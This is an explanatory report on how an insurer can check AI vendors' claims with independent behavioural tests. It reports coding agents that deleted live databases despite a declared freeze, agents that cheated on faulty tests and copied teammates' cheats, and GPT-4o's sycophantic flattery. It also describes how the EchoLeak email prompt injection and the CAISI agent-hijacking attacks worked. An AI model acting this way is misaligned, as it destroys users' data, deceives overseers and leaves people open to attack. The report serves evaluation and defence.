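| How often do jailbreaks succeed? | In 1% of attempts. |
| How many of the 200 requests in our test set succeed at least once in 20 tries? | 36 of 200. |
| How many succeed against the version now on sale, with the instructions and tools our customers will use? | 58 of 200. |

The first two answers would look the same from nearly any vendor. The number in the third depends on how the start-up chose to test. It sent each request once, and 2 of the 200 succeeded. At 1% per try, about 18% of requests succeed at least once in 20 tries, which is 36 out of 200. The assistant did not change between the third answer and the fourth. The number rises again in the last row because the start-up had earlier tested the upstream model with the model developer's safety instructions, which the finished product doesn't use.

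The complete question also has to settle who judges the answers and what the start-up must hand over. It might read:

> Run each request in the attached set 20 times on the version of the assistant that you will supply to us, with the same instructions, tools and safeguards. Tell us how many of the 4,000 answers broke the attached rules, and how many requests produced at least one such answer. Name the product version, the upstream model version, the date of the test, and the person or company that judged the answers. Keep all the answers and send them to us if we ask.

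This meets every requirement the FactSheet researchers set for their top score on performance metrics, except a plan to re-test. The insurer could add that the start-up must repeat the test whenever it changes the upstream model. Running 4,000 short conversations is fairly cheap. Judging the answers costs more, though another model can do most of the judging if a person checks a sample.

Vendors may find it hard to name the upstream version. Wan and colleagues found that six of the 13 developers, including Amazon, Meta and Mistral, disclosed no system for numbering and retiring versions of their models. A start-up that rents a model from one of these six may be able to give only the model's name and the date, and the insurer should then treat the result as applying only to that date.

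With full answers, the insurer can compare vendors that ran the same test, but it should ignore small differences. If one assistant fails on 12 of 200 requests and another on 18, luck could easily explain the gap, because a result of 12 is compatible with a true failure rate of about 3% to 10%. A gap between 12 and 58 is far too large to attribute to luck.

The answer doesn't show how the assistant would respond to requests outside the set. An attacker who reads its refusals and adapts may succeed much more often than a fixed list of 200 requests. The start-up could also train the assistant or adjust its filters to refuse those particular requests. The insurer can guard against this by sending the start-up only half of its requests and trying the other half itself. If the assistant does much worse on the half the start-up never saw, the reported figure overstates how reliably it refuses.

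The insurer also learns little from a low jailbreak rate about the other failures it fears. To test for sycophancy, the insurer could give the start-up 100 questions about the insurer's policies, each with a known correct answer, and have a pretend customer object whenever the assistant answers correctly. The start-up would report how often the assistant then changed its answer. To test for unsafe agent actions, the insurer could supply a practice queue of claims, including near-duplicates from neighbours affected by the same burst pipe, and ask how many valid claims the assistant deleted.

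## Vendor claims set beside independent measurements

A vendor that answers the full jailbreak question gives the insurer a number, but an outsider's test might not reproduce it. Researchers and officials have checked several vendors' claims about how their AI products behave, mostly in law and medicine. These claims concern accuracy rather than jailbreaks, and they come from advertisements, press releases and conversations, where a vendor may be less careful than on a form that becomes part of a contract. But a buyer who asked for a measured result would get the same kind of figure.

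### Legal research tools and false citations

Language models sometimes "hallucinate", meaning they produce false statements that read like fact. In an early legal example, a New York court penalised a lawyer for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which dominate the American legal research market, then began selling AI tools that look up relevant documents before writing an answer. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said the method reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

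Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three of these tools in spring 2024 for their paper *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). They registered a list of 202 legal questions before the test so that they could not later pick questions that made the tools look bad. After pasting each question into each product, they judged the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no sources.

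| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis) | 65% | 18% | about 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | about 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | about 17% |

All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a legal database, so looking up documents helped. But a hallucination rate of one in three answers is still far above "nearly zero".

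LexisNexis's promise may still have been true in a narrow sense, because it covered only whether citations link to real documents. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it named a real case with a working citation, but someone else wrote the opinion. At Thomson Reuters, one executive seemed to use "hallucination" only for invented cases and laws, while another used it for any plausible but completely false response. A vendor could therefore answer "yes" or "no" to "Does your product hallucinate?" depending on the definition.

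The researchers included questions they expected to be hard, such as ones about overturned cases, so the percentages are not rates for ordinary legal work. But trick questions don't explain the results, since accuracy was highest on the 22 questions that contained a mistake for the tool to correct, and hallucinations were still common on general research questions. Those 22 questions are also the closest the study comes to a test of sycophancy. The researchers scored them leniently, counting a refusal as correct if it mentioned that the tool had found no relevant sources.

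Thomson Reuters turned down three requests for access to its main Westlaw tool and provided it only after the researchers published their first results. The company later said that its own tests showed a lower hallucination rate, according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). The post also quotes a legal blog's complaint that the vendors relied on unpublished internal data.

Both companies have since replaced these products, so the 2024 figures don't describe what they sell now. Better evidence is available on newer tools. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) put 200 research questions to three specialist legal products and ChatGPT in July 2025. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing which product had written them. The specialist products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. On an overall mark that also covered sources and presentation, the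 AI products scored 74% to 78% and practising lawyers scored 69%. But Vals AI tests only products whose makers agree, and it lets them withdraw before publication. LawSites (2025) reports that neither Thomson Reuters nor LexisNexis opted in and that a third company, vLex, withdrew. The results therefore don't show whether the two companies' claims have become more accurate.

In April 2026 an American appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, a newer Thomson Reuters tool. The brief cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. One brief can't establish an error rate, but it does show that a promise of real citations doesn't guarantee accurate quotations or sound arguments.

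### A hospital warning system and its successor

Epic Systems makes patient-record software that many American hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had developed and tested it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

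Developers usually report the accuracy of such a model as an AUROC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's model on all the adults their hospital had admitted over about ten months. They measured 0.63, which they called "substantially worse" than Epic's own result. Other outside tests ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

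One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, accepted Epic's analysis and attributed the gap between Epic's results and theirs to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to matter to patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as a warning sign. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model can score well partly by flagging cases that staff already suspect.

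Epic released a second version in 2022, and this time independent measurements supported the company's figure. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems and reported AUROCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92. The old model, running silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84.

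Part of the reason is probably that Epic and the outside researchers now agreed on what they were measuring. Epic trained the new version on a standard clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, and the researchers used the same one. All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own past patients before switching it on, so the result doesn't cover hospitals that skip this step. The alerts may have prompted staff to order the tests and drugs that the definition relies on, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. But the share of patients with sepsis did not change noticeably after the new version went live.

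Even an accurate figure left out much of what a hospital would want to know. With the alarm set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff had to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would develop within 12 hours. The alarm threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or get far too many alarms. Wong and colleagues advise each hospital to test the model on its own patients.

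Results also depend on the model's version. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the original model, and a buyer among them who read the new version's results would have had the wrong figure for its own product.

### Error rates that are hard to check

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. The two limits are equal, so a hospital would have to ask how "critical" differs from "severe".

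The Texas attorney general investigated Pieces Technologies and in 2024 called its figures "likely inaccurate", according to Healthcare Dive. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used the product. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the settlement involved no payment but requires Pieces to explain clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. Pieces told The HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and stands by its rate. The case therefore shows that a regulator doubted the vendor's claim, but it doesn't provide an independent measurement to compare with that claim.

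A hospital would struggle to measure a rate this low itself. Even if it found no severe errors, it would have to check about 300,000 summaries to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000. At five minutes per summary, that is 25,000 hours of a clinician's time. Pieces had announced more than 5.4 million summaries, which was enough material, but somebody still had to compare them with the patients' records. Software could do a first check, but the result would then depend on which errors it missed. A buyer who sees such a low rate on a form should ask how many outputs people checked and what they counted as severe.

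Workado sold a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a piece of text. The company claimed the tool was over 98% accurate across all types of AI-generated text (Federal Register, 2025). The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, which is little better than guessing if half the samples came from people. It also alleged that Workado had trained the model to classify only academic writing, so the company may have had a good result on essays and advertised it for all text. The FTC says its final order bars Workado from making claims about such products without reliable evidence and requires it to keep that evidence.

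An insurer could make the same mistake with a claims assistant. The vendor might report results from tests on short, tidy questions about car insurance, while the insurer's customers upload photographs of handwritten repair bills.

### Twenty approved medical scribes

The comparisons so far each cover a few products at most. An audit in Ontario covered 20 vendors of "AI scribes", which turn a conversation between a doctor and a patient into a medical note. All 20 had passed the same purchasing process and been approved by Supply Ontario, the provincial purchasing agency, for use by doctors and other clinicians. Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123* describes a mix of mandatory and scored requirements.

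In May 2026 Ontario's auditor general, Shelley Spence, reported on tests in which 20 transcription products each processed two simulated consultations. Every product had a problem with accuracy or completeness in at least one consultation, according to *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*. Nine invented information about the patient, 12 recorded something incorrectly and 17 missed key details. Spence also found "missing security and privacy documentation", CHCH reports.

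The vendors ran the recordings through their products themselves and submitted the results, so they could have made the products look better than they were, but the errors still appeared. Supply Ontario approved the products because accuracy counted for only 4% of the available points, while a presence in Ontario counted for 30%. A bidder could have scored zero on accuracy, bias controls and system security and still qualified.

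In *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* (Healthy Debate, 2026), physicians argued that the agency's worst failing in the purchase was relying on what vendors reported about themselves, without independent checks. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) also criticized the low weight given to accuracy, bias and security. The consultant Will Falk criticized the audit instead, telling Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that it had looked at scribes from 2024, which newer ones have overtaken, and that every serious user expects a clinician to check the notes. Falk has a point about the products now on sale, but the approval process would have let through a bad scribe from any year.

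All 20 products had been approved, so buyers could not use approval to tell the nine that invented information from the 11 that did not. Two consultations are also too few to rank the products. If every scribe invented something in a quarter of its notes, about nine of the 20 would be expected to do so at least once in two notes, so the whole difference between the two groups could be luck. The auditor recommended checking that vendors' test samples are large enough and setting minimum scores for accuracy and security, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*.

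### Incidents and the questions that might have caught them

The three incidents below show whether a question on a form could have revealed the fault, regardless of which certificates the makers held. An incident counts against a certificate only if the certificate was valid on the day and covered the product that failed.

In January 2025 the security firm Aim Labs told Microsoft about EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files. An attacker could email an employee hidden instructions, and Copilot could then leak private data without the employee clicking on anything. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by June, and there was no evidence that criminals had used it.

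Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that the email got past a Microsoft filter designed to catch this kind of attack. Microsoft could therefore have truthfully answered yes to the AI-CAIQ's question about filtering hostile input. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, had seen similar attacks on a dozen products. These attacks become possible when a system can read private data, reads material from strangers and can send data out.

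The second incident involved no attacker. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, even though Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) adds that Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission. Replit recovered the data, according to a report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, so the lasting harm was smaller than the first headlines suggested.

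The account of the third incident, from 2026, comes from the founder of the affected company. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, lifeof_jer describes how Cursor, a coding tool running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds with a single request to Railway, which hosted them. The founder blames failures at two vendors and quotes the agent's written "confession". The model produced this confession when asked to explain, so the text may have little to do with why the model sent the request.

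| Incident | A question that would have missed the fault | A question that might have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Do you filter hostile input? | Can the assistant read strangers' messages and private files, and also send data out? |
| Replit | Can customers declare a freeze on changes? | Does anything besides the agent's instructions stop it from changing live data during a freeze? |
| Cursor and Railway | Do you keep backups? | Can one request delete both the data and the backups? |

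The questions in the last column are about states rather than rates, and they would probably have been more useful than another 50 questions about policy. The insurer should ask the hosting company these questions as well as the agent's maker, since the third incident required both an agent that sent a harmful request and a host that carried it out.

These questions, like those on a security form, provide little information about how often a failure will happen. Most useful office assistants read email and private files, so the first question would flag nearly all of them. Two coding agents could have identical permissions even if one ignored a freeze once in ten attempts and the other did so once in 10,000. To tell them apart, the insurer would have to declare a freeze on a practice database and watch what each agent does.

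### Choosing cases because they failed

Among these examples, people chose the incidents and the two regulators' cases because something had gone wrong. Like the breaches at certified companies, they can't show how common the problem is.

The objection is weaker against the legal tests and the Ontario audit. Magesh and colleagues chose products from the two biggest companies in the market and fixed their questions in advance. The Ontario results covered all 20 approved vendors. Studies that confirm a vendor's claims could still be less likely to be published, because they are less exciting. One such study, of Epic's second model, was published, but we can't tell from one example how many were never written.

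*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes a systematic review of medical studies that tested deep learning models, the broad family that includes language models, on data from outside their original dataset. Most models did worse on the new data, and almost a quarter of the studies reported a fall of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. A buyer who reads a score of 0.85 should expect somewhat less and plan for the possibility of 0.75.

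The models in that review were not a random sample of products on sale, because most models never get an outside test. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a 2026 review of research on AI in medicine, found external or multi-site testing in only 5.5% of the records it examined in detail. The untested models may perform worse, if the developers who allow such tests are the more confident ones, or better, if researchers choose to test models they already distrust.

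### Testing whether the paperwork predicts behaviour

The insurer can't tell from any of these comparisons whether vendors with certificates or fuller answers sell better-behaved assistants. That would require a study that collected both vendor claims and independent measurements for many vendors, whether or not anything had gone wrong with their products.

A large buyer's tender would be a good place to start the study. The researchers would include every vendor that applied, because a sample of winners would omit products the paperwork had screened out. Before any testing, two people would independently score each vendor's answers and record its certificates, with their dates and the products they covered. A certificate for a company's payroll system would not count for its claims assistant.

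A separate group who had not seen the paperwork would then test each product as customers would receive it. Every product would get the same inputs and number of tries, and the researchers would publish the pass mark in advance. They would need separate results for jailbreaks, sycophancy and unsafe agent actions, because a careful vendor might do well on one and badly on another.

The analysis would calculate a likelihood ratio for each answer and certificate. Suppose 30% of products fail, and 65% of vendors with sound products hold a certificate, compared with 50% of vendors with failing ones. The likelihood ratio is then 50% divided by 65%, or about 0.77, and seeing the certificate lowers the chance of failure from 30% to about 25%. The study would need about 400 products to have an 80% chance of detecting this 15-point difference in certificate rates. The 20 scribes in Ontario would almost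 certainly be too few.

Shared upstream models make the problem harder. If 100 of the 400 assistants run on the same model, they may fail together, so they provide less evidence than 100 unrelated products would. Well-funded vendors might also be able to afford both a certificate and a better model, in which case the certificate could appear to predict good behaviour when the model's name would predict it just as well. The researchers should therefore compare certified and uncertified vendors that use the same upstream model, and check whether the certificate helps predict behaviour beyond facts the buyer already knows, such as the vendor's size.

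After the tests, the researchers could follow the products for a year or two and record incidents. Customers may not notice bad advice, so the researchers would have to look for incidents by reviewing a random sample of each product's conversations. They would also have to repeat the tests after major updates.

Getting access to the products may be the hardest part. Thomson Reuters refused access at first, and Vals AI's rules let vendors withdraw before anyone sees their scores. If the vendors with the worst results drop out, the rest will look safer than the market as a whole, and any link between paperwork and failure will be harder to see. A public buyer can prevent this by requiring bidders to take the test and let the results be published. Supply Ontario already had each approved vendor's bid and test results in the same file, so a later tender would mainly need more consultations per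 product, outside testers and the records of rejected vendors.

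## What behavioural tests find and what they miss

The insurer needs a way to measure behaviour, whether it joins such a study or only has to choose an assistant. A behavioural test runs the product on chosen inputs and scores what it does. The result depends on the inputs, the number of runs and what the tester counts as a failure.

### Building a test

Suppose the insurer wants to know how often the assistant obeys instructions hidden in repair bills. The insurer prepares 400 realistic bills, each with a hidden line telling the assistant to send claimants' details to an outside address, and asks a practice copy to summarise each bill once. The assistant fails if it tries to send the details, even if the mail system blocks the message. The assistant fails on 20 of the 400 bills, or 5%.

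Testing another 400 bills would probably give a slightly different failure rate. With 20 failures in 400 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 3% to 8%. The insurer would need about four times as many bills to halve that interval.

The insurer should also check the summaries. An assistant that refused to open any bill would never obey a hidden instruction, so it would get a perfect score on this test without summarising anything.

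When failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber them. If an assistant gives 10 harmful answers in 1,000 and the scorer wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, about 20 of the roughly 30 reported failures will be false alarms. Someone should read at least the flagged answers. Reading the full record of a run can also reveal an undeserved pass. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found three instances in which GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, solved an exercise in a hacking test by looking up the solution online.

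NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests agents with scenarios much like the repair bills. An agent gets an ordinary task, but the emails, files or web pages it reads contain malicious instructions. CAISI counts the agent as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a trial on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, with five attacker tasks that ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom.

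The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt, and 80% with 25 attempts. If every attempt at every task had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would almost certainly have produced at least one success. The average was only 80%, so the attacks must have worked easily on some tasks and hardly ever on others. Running the same bill 25 times therefore can't replace testing 25 different bills. The average also doesn't show which harms are likely, and an insurer would care far more about stolen files than about a harmless email.

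### Jailbreaks and hijacked agents

In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were given. In a simulated workplace, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and passed on users' login details.

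Two start-ups, each with a jailbreak policy, a testing process and a SOC 2 report, could have built claims assistants on these models and given the same answers to the same questionnaire. The difference between 94% and 8% is far too large to be due to chance.

The comparison has limits. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models on its own computers, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so it tested the model that a start-up could download, without any filters that DeepSeek adds to its own service. The agency was also working under a presidential plan that directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary presented the results as evidence that "American AI dominates". A buyer might reasonably wonder whether CAISI would have published a less welcome result as readily.

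CAISI's later work is somewhat reassuring. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers another Chinese model that anyone can download. CAISI placed 31 publicly known hijacking attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents, and tried them on each model. It picked the attack that worked best against each model on one set of scenarios, then measured that attack's success on another set. None of the 31 attacks ever hijacked GLM-5.2.

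CAISI then used software that searches for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this search than other downloadable models but fewer than the American models that developers keep on their own servers. This result is weaker evidence than the first because the search covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it. Still, a buyer who had rejected every Chinese model after the DeepSeek comparison would have rejected GLM-5.2, which did fairly well.

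GLM-5.2's results also depended on how testers made the request. CAISI asked the model 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, and it refused most of them, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But when CAISI gave it ten agent tasks that involved turning software flaws into working attacks, it never refused. An assistant could likewise refuse to explain insurance fraud in a chat but help with it when the request looks like ordinary work. Z.ai had published no results of its own for safeguards or agent security, so buyers could not have used the developer's figures to assess either.

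A public competition gives a better idea of what determined attackers can do. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against every model. Asking a vendor whether its assistant can be hijacked is therefore of little use, since an honest vendor using any of the 13 would have to say yes. But the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and more capable models weren't consistently safer. Buyers can learn something from those differences that they can't infer from a model's general reputation.

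### Agents alone and in teams

An agent can also do harm when nobody attacks it. AutomationBench-AA gives agents jobs in simulated business software and scores the share of each job's objectives they complete without breaking set limits. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that measures AI models, reported September 2026 scores of 69% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 67% for Grok 4.6, 62% for GLM-5.3 and 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

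These scores help a buyer find an agent that gets work done, but they don't separate unfinished work from forbidden actions. An agent that leaves duplicate claims in the queue and one that deletes valid claims could get the same score. The insurer would need to ask separately for the number of violations.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured rule-breaking directly in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem and tests for its code. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade tricks to get around the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete as specified. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if its code passed the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

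Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed each teammate's code and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A vendor that tested its agents one at a time could therefore truthfully report a rate of 7% for a product whose agents cheat almost every time once one cheat succeeds. Adding a single sentence to the instructions also raised the rate of cheating. When Vaid told lone agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and weren't given that sentence. A start-up could add such a sentence for clarity and see no reason to test again.

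Cheating rates differed widely between upstream models. After seeing one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1 agents cheated 86% of the time, compared with 9% without one, and GPT-5.6 Terra agents cheated 58% of the time, compared with 17%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The ranking may change with the version or the set-up, so this result alone isn't enough for the insurer to choose a model.

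Vaid's results also show why a yes to "Do you review your agents' work?" gives limited reassurance. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that later saw the cheats in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. With one cheater in the team and no acceptance label, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning.

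Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The amount of cheating depended heavily on the problem. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread to 30% of them on one problem, while none of 3,055 agents cheated on another. About a fifth of the cases that Vaid's detection software flagged in the first experiment were false positives, but almost none were after a revision.

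This doesn't mean that claims agents will cheat 94% of the time. But if several of the insurer's agents share a log of settled claims, and one closes a claim without the required photograph and the system marks it complete, the others might start skipping the photograph too. The insurer would have to test the agents together to find out.

### How often models guess

An insurer would want a model to admit when it doesn't know an answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures how often models guess instead. The test has 3,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and business. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, which also include those it answered only partly or not at all.

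| Model | Developer | Date (2026) | Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October | 4% |

The GPT-6.2 figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at their highest effort setting. Chance can't explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table, because each rate is based on many hundreds of questions. All three developers could presumably tell a buyer truthfully that they measure hallucination and work to reduce it.

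A model that gives fewer wrong answers doesn't necessarily know more. The published scores imply that out of 100 questions, Claude Opus 5.5 gets about 65 right and 17 wrong, while Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 59 right and 5 wrong. Someone who checks every answer might prefer Opus. An insurer whose customers will act on what they read would probably prefer Carbon, since the insurer can pass the questions Carbon leaves unanswered to an employee.

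Vendor rankings can change quickly. Around the start of 2026, VentureBeat reported rates of 88% and 85% for two Google models, against 48% to 58% for models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By October, Google's models had among the lowest rates. OpenAI's rate fell from 92% to 51% between one model and its successor that September. Artificial Analysis has changed some of the questions since, so small changes in the rates mean little. But a buyer who judged vendors once a year could easily have ranked them wrongly.

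A buyer who asked OpenAI for Astra's hallucination rate might have got a very different number from the 51% that Artificial Analysis found. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement of the model at first gave a rate of 4.2%, which the company later changed. The two rates are so far apart that they almost certainly measured different things. OpenAI explained that most test results vary by a few percentage points with the exact version, the surrounding software and the run. That much variation could halve or double a rate of 4.2%, though it would hardly matter to a score of 69%.

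The questions test what a model can recall, whereas the insurer's assistant can look up the policy, so its rate could be much lower, or higher if it misreads what it finds. A common worry is that developers train their models on published test questions. Artificial Analysis checked this across 86 models and found that scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.

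### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

A sycophancy test is incomplete if the pretend customer only disputes correct answers. In some conversations, the customer should point out a real mistake. Suppose one assistant gives way to 30 of 100 unjustified objections and 90 of 100 justified ones, while another gives way to 5 and 10 respectively. The second looks better if the insurer tests only unjustified objections, but it rarely changes its answer at all, so a customer who points out a real error usually won't get it corrected.

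OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy test when the company updated GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI says the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company has been unusually candid about how a series of tests could miss this behaviour.

OpenAI's standard tests covered mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the results on behaviour "generally looked good". The safety tests that could stop a release focused mainly on harm by malicious users, but a model can be sycophantic without a malicious user. OpenAI also tracked hallucination and deception, but mainly to measure progress rather than to decide whether to release a model.

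The trial with a small number of users was misleading. OpenAI compared versions partly by how often users gave an answer a thumbs-up, and people tend to like answers that agree with them, so the trial tended to favour sycophantic answers. The company had also begun to train the model on the same kind of feedback, and it thinks this probably weakened the training signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

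The expert testers who thought the model seemed slightly off did not explicitly name sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. Some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between a few people's impressions and good metrics, and it released the update, which it now says was "the wrong call".

OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, and by Sunday early use and user feedback showed that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm, then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a few days of bad advice reached many people.

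OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and allow behavioural problems to block a release, even based on testers' impressions. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. A buyer can ask a vendor about each of these practices, and the most revealing question might be whether a tester's concerns have ever delayed a release.

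This fault was common enough for users to notice within days, so a fairly short test could probably have found it. Rare faults are harder to find, because a test can target the right behaviour and still not trigger the fault.

### What a clean result allows

If the insurer tests 300 conversations and finds no failures, the true failure rate may still be above zero. The insurer can calculate how high it could plausibly be.

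If the assistant fails with probability *p* in each conversation, independently of the others, the chance that *n* conversations all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The insurer wants the highest *p* that would still give a clean result 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. So *n* × *p* ≈ 3, and

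*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 divided by *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures that would mean in 50,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 5,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |

An insurer with 50,000 conversations a year could have 500 failures a year even if its assistant passed all 300 test trials. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the insurer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. That may be affordable if software can score them, for example by checking whether the assistant tried to send an email, but much less so if a person has to judge whether each piece of insurance advice was sound.

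The bound is the highest failure rate compatible with the result, and the true rate may be far lower. But the bound can also be too low if the scorer misses failures. If it misses half of them, 300 apparently clean conversations rule out only rates above about 2%. A single failure in 300 conversations raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

Trials are often less independent than they look. In Vaid's experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 had no failures across 84 agents, which gives an upper bound of about 3.6% on its failure rate if the trials were independent. But Vaid usually reached 84 by giving each of 14 problems to six agents. If agents facing the same problem always behaved alike, there would be only 14 independent trials, and the bound would be about 20%. The right figure is probably somewhere in between. An insurer that buys "1,000 test conversations" should ask how many different situations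 they contain.

### Attackers who adapt

The rule of three also assumes that the test conversations and the real ones are drawn at random from the same pool. This is a fair assumption for customers asking about flood cover, but not for a thief, who chooses messages deliberately.

If one hidden instruction in 10,000 gets past the assistant's defences, an insurer that tries 300 at random has a 97% chance of seeing no failure. A thief who uses software to try 10,000 variants has about a 63% chance of finding one that works, and can then put it in every repair bill. The failure rate for those bills may be close to 100%, even though the insurer tested honestly and calculated correctly.

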